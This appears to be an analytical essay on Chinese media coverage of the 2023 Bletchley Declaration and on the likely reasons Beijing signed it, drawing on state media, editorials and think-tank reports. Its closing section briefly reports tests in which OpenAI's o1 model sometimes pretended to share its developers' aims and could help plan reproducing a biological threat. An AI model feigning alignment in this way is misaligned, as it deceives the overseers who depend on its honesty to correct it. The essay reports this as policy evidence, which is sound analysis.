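The other three pieces are opinion. China Daily's *China's AI initiative serves common good* (2023) is an editorial in the paper's Hong Kong edition. CGTN published two signed columns, Bosu's *China's presence glorifies the AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) and Naderi's *Bletchley Declaration* (2023). The South China Morning Post is not state media, since Alibaba owns it.

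| Item, November 2023 | Kind | Names the declaration | Mentions catastrophic risk | Promotes the Initiative | Stresses developing countries | Mentions the second day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xing, China Daily, 1st | News | No | No | Yes | Yes | Date only |
| Xinhua, 1st | News | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| CGTN, 1st, updated 2nd | News | No | No | Yes | Yes | Date only |
| Gale and Xing, China Daily, 2nd | News | Yes, lower down | Only in a remark by Elon Musk | Yes | Yes | No |
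| Global Times, 2nd | News with quoted experts | Yes, first sentence | Yes, first sentence | Yes | Yes | Yes, sessions closed to China |
| Gale and Xing, China Daily, 3rd | News | Yes, near the top | As the view of "some scientists", and Musk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bosu, CGTN, 3rd | Signed opinion | Yes | No | Yes | No | Date only |
| Naderi, CGTN, 4th | Signed opinion | Yes | "Existential risks", as the EU's concern | No | No | No |
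| China Daily, Hong Kong edition, 6th | Editorial | Yes | No | Yes | In passing | In a photo caption |
| Tang, Science and Technology Daily, 7th | News | Yes | Only in a quotation from an EU official | Yes | Yes | Date only |

The ten items are only part of what these outlets published that week, so a "No" applies only to the article, not to the outlet's full coverage. Nine of the ten promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative, but only Global Times reported that the declaration itself warned of catastrophe.

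None of the ten reported Wu's calls for human control of AI and for testing based on risk levels. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, had put human control in its headline, and Concordia AI included it in a summary only a few sentences long. The state outlets wrote more vaguely about strengthening "risk management".

None of them reported that Wu attended the ministerial meeting on 2 November either.

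### Xinhua's account of the speech

Xinhua's report covers Wu's speech, which he gave after Britain had published the declaration, so timing does not explain why Xinhua left the declaration out. Xing's China Daily item also omits it, but Xing may have written the item before the summit opened. China Daily posted it in the early afternoon, British time, but it relays a China Central Television (CCTV) report on what Wu was expected to say. CGTN updated its report on 2 November and still did not mention the declaration.

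Xinhua's report mostly paraphrases the Initiative's introduction. According to Xinhua, the delegation believed that AI governance "has a bearing on the fate of all of humanity". The official English version of the Initiative, published by the Cyberspace Administration of China, has "bears on the future of humanity". The Chinese text uses *mingyun*, which means "fate". Xinhua's next points, about a "common, cooperative and sustainable" idea of security and giving development and security equal importance, also follow the introduction in order. These sentences seem to be a new translation of a Chinese account of the delegation's position.

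That account probably came from the science ministry. Global Times reported that the ministry had published Wu's speech on its website on 1 November, and cited it for a sentence that appears almost word for word in Xinhua's report. If the ministry was the source, Xinhua's report is about as close to an official readout as English-language readers got. An account of what a delegation said at a conference can easily leave out a document agreed beforehand, so the omission of China's signature does not show that the ministry was hiding it.

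Other state outlets reused Xinhua's text. It appeared on a government website about the Belt and Road programme and in China Daily's Hong Kong edition, and Xinhua Silk Road and CGTN each published it as *China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023). Because all four carried the same account, they are not independent evidence of what Beijing thought important.

The New Times in Rwanda republished a later Xinhua feature, *World Insights* (2023), with a headline about "ethics, sovereignty concerns". The sovereignty concern comes from the Initiative's second proposal, as the declaration does not mention sovereignty. In its first report, on 1 November, Xinhua wrote that the delegation "will carry out" bilateral talks with other countries. In the feature, it wrote in the caption to a photograph from 2 November that the delegation had "carried out" those talks. Xinhua did not name the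 countries in either report.

### The declaration in the other news reports

China Daily gave the declaration more prominence each day. Xing's report on 1 November did not mention it. Gale and Xing's report, posted early on 2 November, Beijing time, began with Wu's willingness to communicate about AI safety and mentioned the declaration only after his remarks on the Global South. It credited the information to Britain's technology department and described the signatories as "27 countries and the European Union". Their follow-up began with an agreement among 28 nations and mentioned Wu later.

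The follow-up also described frontier AI as something that "some scientists warn could pose a risk to humanity's very existence". This warning is stronger than anything in the declaration, but Gale and Xing did not attribute it to the governments. Both reports ended with Musk's speculation on a podcast that AI programmed by "extinctionists" might try to wipe out humanity. A reader of China Daily could therefore read scientists' and Musk's views on extreme risks without learning that China had accepted the possibility of catastrophic harm.

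Tang's article explained the declaration in the most detail. It quoted the opening principles and gave most of the definition of frontier AI, but stopped just before the sentences on misuse, loss of control and catastrophic harm. It mentioned catastrophe only near the end, in a quote from the European Commission's Věra Jourová, who said that "for the really big global catastrophic risks, we need to have China on board".

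The gap is notable given who owns the newspaper. But Tang's article was largely a digest of foreign reporting, quoting the Guardian, CNBC, Politico Europe and the start-up news site Sifted, and it did not particularly defend the summit. It quoted Paul Teather, the head of a British AI company, who wanted concrete policies and ways of holding people to account to follow quickly. It also covered France's defence of open-source AI, on which Wu had just taken a similar position. Science and Technology Daily (2023) printed the piece on 9 November under another name, Long Chen, with Tang as the page's editor, so it is unclear who wrote it. Nearly all the foreign quotations about China were favourable.

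### Global Times and the "small circle"

Global Times reported in its first sentence that China, the United States, Britain and the EU had signed a declaration that AI "poses catastrophic risk to humanity". This overstates the declaration, in which governments recognised only a "potential" for catastrophic harm. The same sentence quotes a "need for international action", a phrase that is not in the declaration. The newspaper cited the Guardian for the number of signatories and may have taken the rest of its summary from the British press, so the opening is weak evidence that party officials had decided to emphasise catastrophe.

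The article then turned to China's place in AI governance. Li Zonghui, a legal scholar at the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, said the declaration showed that the future model for dealing with AI risks had "officially been formed". This overstated the declaration, which has no binding obligations. Li thought China could represent the Global South and also offer it an alternative to Western regulation. He argued that the gap in AI technology between rich and poor countries was already huge and that governance should not widen it.

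Li said the EU imposes rules in advance, while China lets companies use the technology commercially and regulates when necessary, which leaves "more room for innovations to flourish". China's rules for chatbots did come after ChatGPT. But in November 2023, Chinese companies had to register their models before opening them to the public, and several had just announced that they had done so. Global Times itself cited the new ethics-review rules, which apply to some research before development starts.

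The second half of the article, headed "Toxic competition", covered China's exclusion from some sessions. It quoted Dowden's remark about like-minded countries and mentioned earlier reports that Britain might admit China to only half of the summit. It called British concern about spying one of several "unfounded excuses". Qin An, of an expert committee at the China Society of Police Law, said the like-minded countries were following an American strategy to form a "small circle" of core allies against China.

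Global Times published this at about 1 p.m. UK time on 2 November, while the summit was still going on. Qin was therefore responding to Dowden's remark and the earlier reports, and probably not to the safety testing statement. He did not mention the ministerial meeting that was open to China. His complaint was compatible with government policy, since it matches the Initiative's opposition to "exclusive groups", but Wu is not reported to have made it at the summit. An expert in a party newspaper could make the point more aggressively than a vice minister attending as a guest.

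Neither expert held a government post, according to the article's descriptions. Their views are best read as ones that a party newspaper considered acceptable to print. The same article treated the declaration as a success for China and the summit's organisers as hypocrites.

### The editorial and the columns

China Daily's Hong Kong editorial linked the declaration to Chinese policy by comparing it with the Initiative. After describing the Initiative's proposals on sovereignty, terrorism, military AI and equal rights, it argued that "its spirit is similar to the newly issued Bletchley Declaration", citing the declaration's passage on developing AI safely and using its opportunities "for good and for all". The two documents share those aims, but the editorial did not mention their differences, including the declaration's warning of catastrophic harm. It presented the Initiative as the main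 achievement and the declaration as a similar text that came later, and it did not say that China had signed the declaration.

The editorial argued that nobody with a basic knowledge of AI could leave China out, because Chinese institutions had filed 29,863 AI patent applications the previous year, over 40% of the world's total. It blamed "scatterbrained Western politicians" for trying to bias the discussion beforehand. It ended by recalling the wartime codebreakers at Bletchley Park and proposing that experts use AI against new common enemies, including sectarian violence and white supremacists. It presented AI there as partly a cause of extremism and partly a weapon against it, with no mention of loss of control over AI.

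The unsigned editorial in a state-owned newspaper is better evidence of the official line than either CGTN column. Rabi Sankar Bosu, an Indian contributor to Chinese media, mostly defended China against its critics in his column. He treated former prime minister Liz Truss's objection to China's invitation as an example of "anti-Chinese culture" in the West, and quoted Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's defence of the invitation with approval. He presented the summit as a chance for countries to discuss the Initiative. A Chinese website about the country's diplomacy reposted the column, which suggests some official approval, but Bosu was not speaking for the government.

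Bobby Naderi, a journalist in London, was much warmer about the declaration. He wrote that China had agreed to work with the United States, the EU and others to "jointly control" AI risks, and hoped Britain would act as a go-between. He thought all three powers understood that AI had to respect human rights. His column was the only one of the ten items that did not mention the Initiative. CGTN noted above the column that the views in it were not necessarily the broadcaster's, so it would be a mistake to attribute Naderi's enthusiasm to Beijing.

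### What Chinese-language readers could learn

The comparison has much less evidence on domestic coverage, with nothing from the Communist Party's main newspaper, People's Daily, or from CCTV's own bulletins. Xing and CGTN relay small parts of what CCTV and its parent, China Media Group, reported. These parts deal with the Initiative and developing countries, and are not enough to show whether Chinese television mentioned the declaration.

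Two longer articles in Chinese give some idea of the coverage available. redian.news (2023) reposted the first, from about the time of the summit, without naming the original publisher, so it may not come from state media. According to the article, the Chinese delegation also "co-signed" (*lianshu*) the declaration, which it called an important outcome of the meeting. The article quoted the declaration's warning of "catastrophic" harm and included a full Chinese translation, including the references to human rights and fundamental freedoms. Its passages on Wu's attendance read like an official notice and closely match Xinhua's English report.

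If the sentence on co-signing came from the science ministry, the ministry plainly told Chinese readers that China had signed the declaration, which Xinhua had not told foreign readers. There is slight evidence that it did not come from the ministry, because Global Times cited the Guardian for the signing even though it had evidently seen the ministry's website. The original notice would settle the question, but the surviving copies of its wording do not.

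The second article, *首届AI峰会落幕,《布莱奇利宣言》能否防止“智能叛变”?* (Cui and Chen, 2023), appeared in the Chinese-language edition of Global Times around 11 November, a few days after the ten English items. Cui and Chen asked in the headline whether the declaration could prevent an AI "mutiny", but their article was calmer than the newspaper's English report. It did not mention like-minded countries or a small circle. It listed Wu among the prominent guests, together with Harris and Sunak, but left out that Britain had kept him out of their session on the second day.

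Cui and Chen did describe the declaration's two main risks, misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", but in translation the second became "unconscious control" (*wuyishi kongzhi*), which might cause "huge" risks. Yao Jia, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, said misuse meant things like generating malicious code or deceptive emails, while "unconscious control" meant hallucination, where a model trained on flawed data produces false statements that people believe.

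The article's headline suggested an AI mutiny, but its examples were false answers and a factory accident. Hallucination is a real problem, which Chinese regulators had already tried to address, but it is very different from an AI system resisting human control. The article also discussed whether AI might turn on people, citing an industrial robot in South Korea that had killed a worker because it could not tell him from a box of vegetables. A robotics entrepreneur, Huang Xiaoqing, recommended firewalls and special instructions to stop robots from ever harming humans.

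The translation of this passage reposted by redian.news is also wrong. It attributes the risk to accidental control problems "consistent with human intent", which is nearly the opposite of the English meaning. The two articles even spell Bletchley with different Chinese characters. The mistranslations look more like unfamiliarity with the vocabulary than an attempt to tone the declaration down, since the redian.news version translated "catastrophic" accurately. Still, a Chinese reader relying on either article would have struggled to understand what the governments meant by loss of control.

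Cui and Chen also quoted Yi Zeng, who had attended the summit and later represented China on the State of the Science report's panel. He wanted 40 or more countries at the next summit. He acknowledged that Bletchley had not been a purely Western meeting, but said that only the United Nations was suitable for the broadest and most inclusive form of AI governance. Liang Huaixin, of the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, thought the world was still proposing initiatives and lacked binding rules that everyone accepted. He was particularly worried about Western countries controlling or "capturing" AI platforms.

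Zeng's preference for the UN matches the Initiative, which the article quoted on this point. He was on the national expert committee on AI governance, so he was closer to the government than Li or Qin. But he had signed the scientists' warning at Ditchley Park, which went much further than official policy, and there is no reason to treat everything he said as a government position.

Global Times attacked the West more directly in English than in Chinese, and the fullest version of the declaration was in Chinese. But two articles of different kinds and dates are not enough to show that the authorities had prepared separate messages for domestic and foreign audiences.

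### The foreign ministry and the ambassador

China's diplomats said little about the summit while it was on. Spokesperson Wang Wenbin took questions on both days, but the foreign ministry's English transcripts, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Wang Wenbin's Regular Press Conference on November 1, 2023* and the equivalent for 2 November, do not mention Bletchley. Among state media, Xinhua asked about a visit by Cuba's prime minister, CCTV about the Middle East and the UN Security Council, and Global Times about waste water from the Fukushima nuclear plant. By contrast, on the day Xi Jinping launched the Initiative, the ministry had published a question and answer on its significance, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

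Ambassador Zheng Zeguang made the clearest official statement for a British audience in The Times of London on 11 November. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs reproduces the text in *Chinese Ambassador to the UK Zheng Zeguang Publishes an Article* (2023). Zheng mentioned Bletchley Park in his first sentence and called AI "a double-edged sword", but he did not mention the declaration. He described the growth of China's AI industry and then the Initiative's proposals. He called China "an advanced AI power", whereas CGTN had introduced China's position with the words "As a developing country".

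Zheng also drew selectively on the Initiative. He included risk testing and the objection to exclusive groups, but dropped the lines that seemed aimed at the American chip controls. He also left out the requirement that AI always remain under human control, although British readers had just heard their prime minister warn about losing that control.

As ambassador, Zheng spoke for the government in a way that Li, Qin and Naderi did not, so his not mentioning the declaration is more significant than their praise of it. This does not mean that Beijing regretted signing, since Zheng was there to promote Chinese proposals, and British ministers were already publicising the declaration as Britain's achievement.

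## Why Beijing signed

No Chinese official appears to have explained publicly why the government endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. Every account of its motives is therefore inferred from what China said and did around the summit or later.

A few official or semi-official statements come close to explaining why Beijing signed, but none is about the signature itself. According to Xinhua, the delegation called the summit "an important platform for dialogue". In the article republished by the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ambassador Zheng Zeguang wrote that China was "an advanced AI power" and thought it was time to outline its own vision. The fullest statement is a Global Times editorial published hours before the summit opened, *Do not interpret China's participation in global AI safety summit narrowly* (2023). It said that China was sending representatives because it believed this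 was necessary. It also said that the world needed to agree on a "steering wheel and brakes" for AI, so that the technology would not become a tool of hegemony for some major countries or make new kinds of large-scale crime easier. This argument contains two motives, fear of the technology and resentment of American power.

Different parts of the Chinese government may also have had different views. *Central Financial Work Conference + US-China military communications + AI summit*, a November 2023 briefing from MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China, noted growing competition between Chinese bureaucracies over AI diplomacy. Science ministry officials could have welcomed a bigger international role while foreign ministry officials were thinking mainly about the United States. It is not publicly known who approved the text.

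### Attending and endorsing

China made two decisions, to attend the summit and to sign the declaration, and a reason for one is not always a reason for the other. It had accepted the invitation by 26 October and the declaration's text by the morning of 1 November. A government can attend a summit without signing its declaration, as the United States and Britain did in Paris in 2025.

China could have had most of the benefits of attending without signing the declaration. Wu Zhaohui could still have given the same speech, met the same ministers and promoted the Global AI Governance Initiative. An explanation of the endorsement therefore has to cover why China accepted a text that warned of catastrophic harm, which its own Initiative did not, and that left out China's complaints about technology barriers and its proposal for a UN institution.

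But attending made it harder to refuse to sign, because some of China's reasons for going were also reasons not to stand apart from the other countries there. If Wu had withheld China's agreement, China would have been the obvious exception in a group that included Brazil, India and Kenya as well as the Western countries. Concordia AI reported that Sunak told Elon Musk after the summit that China had "ended up signing the same communique that everyone else did".

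### A place in rule-making

Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, gives the clearest version of the first explanation. Chinese officials had repeatedly worried that other countries would exclude China from international governance. Signing the declaration helped China's leaders keep a role in it, whether or not they shared the declaration's concerns.

China had this ambition before ChatGPT was released. Its 2017 national AI plan said it would "actively participate in global governance of AI", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, an article from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. RUSI's *How China and the UK are Seeking to Shape the Global AI Discourse*, published by a British defence think tank before the summit, concluded from the rush of new Chinese language models that China wanted to be "anything but a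 passive observer". The Global Times editorial also appealed to China's status, arguing that it would be ironic to hold a "global" summit without the world's largest market for AI applications.

Beijing had reason to fear exclusion. On 30 October, two days before the summit, the G7, which does not include China, announced its own code of conduct for AI developers. Robert Trager, an expert on AI governance at Oxford, told Henshall that Washington preferred to reserve advanced AI for its allies and coordinate with small groups like the G7. Bletchley was one of the few places outside the UN where China could discuss frontier AI with the countries building it.

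Beijing acted as one would expect if it mainly wanted a seat in international AI safety talks. It signed a text that left out many of its demands, and its science ministry told reporters that Wu had been present on the second day. According to DigiChina, China also took part in every AI safety summit before Paris. In February 2025, Chinese institutions launched CnAISDA, which they describe as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, found that its main job was to represent China abroad, with few signs that it would test models itself. They thought the government backed it mostly out of a desire for global participation. The decision to back CnAISDA came after the decision to sign at Bletchley, but the two were similar.

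Beijing put limited effort into being recognised, which counts against this explanation. It sent a vice minister, and the two Chinese companies sent regional managers. Triolo wrote in The Wire China that allowing the heads of Tencent and Baidu to take part would be a major sign that Beijing was taking the process seriously. Zheng did not mention the declaration even when addressing a British audience. This suggests that China wanted to keep a place in the talks with little effort, but still preferred the UN.

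### Concern about dangerous AI

A second possibility is that Chinese officials signed because they believed the warning. Sheehan leaves open whether China's conduct reflected "genuine concern or simply geopolitical maneuvering". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, lists the declaration among encouraging Chinese statements in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). But MIRI chose the statements because they were promising, so the list cannot show how influential such views were in Beijing.

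By 2023 some people with access to China's leaders were worried about AI. One was Gao Wen, the director of a major AI laboratory and, according to Sheehan, the only scientist to have led a Politburo study session on AI. In 2021 Gao co-wrote a paper on artificial general intelligence, meaning a system with broad human-like abilities. Gao and his co-authors argued that such a system might far surpass human intelligence if it could repeatedly improve itself, and that without sufficient countermeasures the result would "inevitably be catastrophic". In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of AI held a full-day forum on frontier AI safety with leading Chinese and Western scientists.

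It is less clear that officials had absorbed this by November. Chinese leaders had long called for AI to be safe and controllable, but Sheehan thinks they originally meant national security and sovereign control over the technology rather than technical safety. The regulators' focus on content also shows that officials can be very concerned about AI without having catastrophe in mind.

The most interesting evidence is what Wu told a forum in Beijing in March 2024, less than five months after Bletchley. According to the China Development Research Foundation, he said that AI might surpass humans in some fields and threaten humanity's common interests, and that living with AI while keeping it safe and controllable was a major challenge for the world. This warning was stronger than anything reporters quoted from his speech in Britain, and much gloomier than his remarks on superintelligence in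 June 2023.

However, the warning was a small part of Wu's speech. He listed the danger after false information, privacy and emotional dependence, and he also urged China to explore several routes to general AI. When he described China's international work on AI governance, he mentioned UNESCO, a UN advisory body and a new General Assembly resolution, but not Bletchley. Wu seems to have taken the danger seriously without thinking that China should slow down.

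There is little direct evidence that fear of catastrophe motivated China's top leaders in 2023, though it plausibly motivated some of the scientists and officials involved. China's own Initiative did not warn of catastrophe, and China had not introduced compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities by mid-2025. Both the warning and early adoption of the tests would have been likely if this fear had been the main motive.

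### Chip controls and time to catch up

Bill Drexel, the Washington analyst who heard an allusion to the American chip controls in Wu's speech, also suggested that joining discussions of AI safety might give China more time to work on its own AI. He was explaining why officials might have approved the Chinese scientists' warning, not why China signed the declaration. He told Henshall that if China's leaders believed export restrictions had made it impossible to keep pace with the United States, they might push for stricter international safety measures to slow American companies down.

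In ChinaTalk, Matt Clifford explained why an agreement was possible at that moment. He recalled that China felt it was behind and that the export controls seemed to be working. A country that thought it was ahead might have asked "why would we engage in this at all?" Clifford did not claim that China signed in order to catch up.

The declaration slowed nobody down, which weakens the idea that China signed to buy time. OpenAI and Google could still train their next models as planned. A government that hoped to restrain them would have wanted binding limits, and there is no sign that China asked for any. The text promised only more research and another meeting, though it might have been a first step towards stricter rules.

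Clifford's reasoning also implies that China would lose interest as it caught up. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that Singer and colleagues took as proof that China's frontier AI was globally competitive. CnAISDA appeared the following month. Feeling behind may have made China more flexible in 2023, but it was evidently not China's only reason for joining these discussions.

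The idea that China wanted a platform to oppose the chip controls has better support. The Global Times editorial called opposition to exclusive groups and "unilateral coercive measures" a key to agreement between China, the United States and the EU. Triolo reported that Chinese officials were especially upset that the October rules had targeted two Chinese chip designers, Biren Technology and Moore Threads. But Wu could have used the platform without signing anything, and the text he endorsed did not mention chips. If the controls had been Beijing's main concern at Bletchley, it could have refused to sign in protest, but it seems to have kept the two issues separate.

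### Leadership of developing countries

Chinese diplomats have continued to stress the Initiative's appeal to the Global South. In October 2024, China's delegation told the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons that cooperation with developing countries and aid for them were a core part of the Initiative (*中国代表团在禁化武组织第107届执理会第10项议题"新兴技术"下的发言*, 2024).

In July 2024, according to the same statement, the UN General Assembly unanimously adopted a Chinese resolution on building AI capacity, with 143 countries as co-sponsors. That autumn, China and Zambia held a high-level meeting on the subject at the UN, where China presented a plan with ten actions on infrastructure, training, data and other needs.

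Bletchley was a poor place to pursue the same goal of leading the developing world. The meeting was small, and Britain chose the guests. Hall and Ray welcomed the presence of eight governments from the Global South, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Rwanda, but called the region's representation outside governments "middling at best". The declaration supported help for poorer countries without giving them a larger say. If China had signed mainly to lead these countries, it would probably have won more for them in the text, or at least publicized what it had won. Xinhua reported China's demands on their behalf but did not mention the declaration.

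This motive explains Wu's speech and state media's coverage of it better than it explains the signature. But it may have made refusal less attractive, since China would have been rejecting a text that dealt with the development gap and that several developing countries had accepted.

### Relations with Washington and London

Some analysts saw a connection between China's endorsement of the declaration and the meeting between Presidents Xi Jinping and Joe Biden in San Francisco on 15 November, two weeks after the summit. Both governments were preparing for the meeting when China endorsed the declaration. It was Xi's first visit to the United States in six years (Horsfall, *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat at the table*, South China Morning Post).

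Sim reported one foreign policy expert's view that AI and climate change could become "new ballast stones" for US-China relations, keeping them steady during disputes. Richard Ghiasy of the Leiden Asia Centre called cooperation on AI regulation "low-hanging fruit" for the two presidents. Beijing was also sending other friendly signals. MERICS noted that a senior Chinese general, Zhang Youxia, had just spoken of the need to improve defence ties with the United States, more than a year after China suspended military communications, though he rebuked Washington over Taiwan and the South China Sea in the same speech.

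If this explanation is right, China would be expected to avoid a public quarrel at Bletchley and hold talks with the United States after the summit. Wu is not reported to have used the Initiative's harshest lines about coercion. Triolo expected the two presidents to set up a working group on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva the following May to discuss the technology's risks.

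Still, signing was an indirect way to please Washington. The American ambassador in London had stressed that the invitation came from Britain. A refusal might have raised tensions before the San Francisco summit, but signing a British declaration was only a small gesture towards the United States. Rebecca Arcesati of MERICS warned observers to lower their expectations of US-China cooperation on AI safety.

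Drexel was blunter, telling Henshall that the United States had declared "something close to economic war on China" over AI. He also passed on a complaint from American diplomats that China used shared concerns, such as climate and biological risks, as tools in its wider rivalry with Washington. If they were right, the diplomatic explanation for China's signature would be stronger and the safety explanation weaker. Trager did not think that bad relations ruled out a real shared interest. The United States and the Soviet Union did not get along, but they cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty. Similarly, China could have signed because it saw a common danger, whatever it expected from Biden.

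There is less evidence that China signed for the sake of relations with Britain. The Global Times editorial called interpretations of China's attendance as a sign of a thaw with London "somewhat narrow and limited". This is weak evidence against that motive, because a party newspaper would be unlikely to present the trip as a favour to Sunak.

A British government photograph dated 2 November and published in ChinaTalk shows Wu and Technology Secretary Michelle Donelan at a bilateral meeting. Contact continued under the next British government. *China and the UK Hold a Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that officials from both countries met in Beijing in May 2025 and agreed to keep coordinating on AI governance. It stresses the UN's Global Digital Compact and help for developing countries, and does not mention Bletchley. Better relations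 with Britain look more like a welcome result of the summit than a reason for signing the declaration.

### The low cost of signing

The last explanation is that China gave up almost nothing by signing. Sheehan points out that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Arcesati thought Britain had chosen "the lowest common denominator" so that countries with very different interests and values could take part.

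The summit's subject also made signing easier. Hall and Ray suggested that rival governments could unite more easily around "nebulous long-term risks" than around immediate disputes over copyright, misinformation and elections. Governments can warn of a possible future catastrophe without taking sides between their own companies and those companies' critics.

Some Chinese commentators had low expectations for the summit. In Global Times' *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, published just before the event, an expert named Shen said that Western countries usually gave such declarations little attention after a summit. If officials in Beijing thought the same, they had little reason to argue over the Bletchley Declaration's wording.

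Even the references to human rights were easy for China to accept, because it had already signed international agreements that conflicted with its conduct at home. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China used its advanced work on computer vision for domestic surveillance, "perhaps somewhat counter to the values" in those agreements.

Signing had little downside, which explains why nothing stopped China from doing it, but not what China hoped to gain. It still carried some risk, since other governments, or Chinese scientists, could now quote the warning of catastrophe back at Beijing. The refusals in Paris also suggest that governments do not treat such texts as empty. China must therefore have seen at least a small benefit in signing.

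### Which explanations fit together

The explanations differ in how well they account for the two decisions:

| Explanation | Reason to attend | Reason to endorse the text |
|---|---|---|
| A place in rule-making | Strong | Fairly strong; refusal would have weakened China's claim to a seat |
| Concern about dangerous AI | Moderate | Moderate; it would explain accepting the word "catastrophic", but the text required little action |
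| A platform against chip controls | Moderate | Weak; the text does not mention them |
| Time to catch up | Weak | Weak; the text slowed nobody down |
| Leadership of developing countries | Moderate | Weak; the text gave them no larger say |
| Relations with Washington and London | Moderate | Moderate; refusal would have been awkward before the Biden–Xi meeting |
| Low cost | Removed an obstacle | Removed the main obstacle, but offered no benefit |

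Some of these motives conflict. Leaders who were frightened enough of AI to want firm action should have been disappointed by a text that let each government act only "as appropriate". Stressing how little the text required therefore weakens the case that Beijing signed out of deep concern, though milder concern would still fit. Attacking the chip controls at the summit would also have worked against calmer relations with Washington, and the restraint in Wu's reported remarks suggests that he gave more weight to good relations. A government trying to slow its rivals down would have gained nothing from a declaration that set no limits.

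Other motives are compatible, though they appear to conflict. China can present itself as both an advanced AI power and a champion of developing countries, and its officials did so within the same fortnight. Its leaders can also fear AI and still want to develop it as fast as possible. Sheehan writes that Chinese scholars and policy advisers often quote an old party saying, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." On that view, falling behind is usually a more urgent danger than AI itself.

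Beijing most likely signed because it wanted to stay in the international discussion of frontier AI, and the declaration required so little that there was no good reason to give up its place. The upcoming meeting with Biden made a public refusal even less attractive. Concern about the technology probably made the warning of catastrophe easier to accept, particularly for officials who listened to China's leading scientists, but the evidence from 2023 does not show that this concern was decisive.

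### What China did afterwards

China's leaders continued to discuss extreme risk after the summit, which is some evidence that their reasons for signing were not only diplomatic.

In July 2024 the party's Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for several years, called for China to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Because *anquan*, the word translated as "safety", can also mean "security", Sheehan looked at where the sentence appeared in the document. It was in a part on threats to the public, after food and drug safety and biosecurity, while content produced by generative AI was covered in a different section. He concluded that the leaders had large-scale dangers in mind. The follow-up was mixed, with an official explanation mentioning jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations, and a People's Daily article calling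 for research into "frontier safety technology".

*How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* (Singer, 2024) adds that a study guide to the plenum, which Xi helped to edit, linked AI safety to national security. Premier Li Qiang and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had warned about loss of control by October 2024, and Xi was still calling for human control in July 2026, so concern about losing control of AI was well established at the top of the Chinese government.

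Singer says that China's leaders have repeatedly praised Bletchley, but he gives no examples, and official texts more often credit China's own proposals. In *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Ma describes the Initiative as "charting the course for global AI governance".

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister and a leading figure in CnAISDA, has come closest to saying how China's signature fits into its policy. She spoke on 9 February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit, according to Tsinghua University. The published version, *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), divides Chinese concerns about AI safety into two main levels. One is the risks of existing applications, which China addresses through its domestic rules. The other is "future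 AI risks and international cooperation", where Fu places both the Initiative and the Bletchley signature.

Fu's account gives some support to the idea that China signed out of concern about future AI. But her heading combines risk with cooperation, so it is unclear which mattered more, and she immediately turns to the UN resolution for developing countries. She was also a retired official presenting China's new safety body to a foreign audience, and she does not say why the government signed.

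China's statements about safety have led to some action at home, but less than one would expect from a government whose main concern was catastrophe. A 2025 framework from bodies under the Cyberspace Administration, for example, covers extreme risks. But in June of that year, Singer and colleagues found that China had not turned its international engagement into substantial domestic policy on AI safety, particularly rigorous testing of its own frontier models. Some member institutions of CnAISDA did test whether models could advise people on making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of these tests was sometimes unclear.

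Chinese companies have a similar record. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul summit's voluntary safety commitments had fulfilled them, although compliance was patchy worldwide. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments. But the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a strategy for reducing frontier risks and results from its own evaluations.

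The later summits add a little evidence about why Beijing signed. At Seoul in May 2024, CSIS reported, China again took part only in the ministerial meeting, and Zhipu AI became the first Chinese company to sign the safety commitments. At Paris in February 2025, a vice premier represented China, and CnAISDA launched alongside the summit. China's participation in the 2026 New Delhi summit is a poor test of its concern about catastrophe, because the organisers had moved the focus from safety to development, innovation and investment.

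That description of New Delhi comes from *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao Xu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. It argues that Western countries have gradually given safety less emphasis, noting that Britain and the United States have renamed their AI safety institutes. The report still describes security risks as a "bottom-line issue" and calls for clear red lines, but much of it is about the gap between rich and poor countries, and it treats the UN as the main channel for governance. Fudan is not the government, but these priorities are close to those of the Initiative in 2023. They fit the explanations based on rule-making and developing countries at least as well as the one based on fear.

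Beijing has also stayed interested in talking to Washington. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI Safety Dialog* reports that China announced a new dialogue on AI as a formal outcome of a later summit, before the United States had issued any statement.

### Why later conduct is weak evidence

The summit may itself have changed Chinese views, which is the main difficulty with using the leaders' warnings in 2024 to explain why Beijing signed. Singer and colleagues think that including prominent Chinese figures at Bletchley and in other international forums helped to make AI safety a legitimate policy priority in China. If they are right, the warnings were partly a result of China's participation.

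The technology changed too. In October 2024 Singer cited tests in which OpenAI's new o1 model sometimes pretended to share its developers' aims and could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat. Someone who thought the declaration was exaggerated in November 2023 could reasonably have changed their mind within a year.

Most of the later evidence also fits more than one motive. A premier who warns about losing control of AI may be frightened of it, may want China to sound like a responsible power, or both. Actions that require a sacrifice, such as forcing Chinese companies to delay models that failed a safety test, would be more informative. But their absence would not prove that officials were insincere in 2023, because governments often worry about a problem for years before they regulate it.

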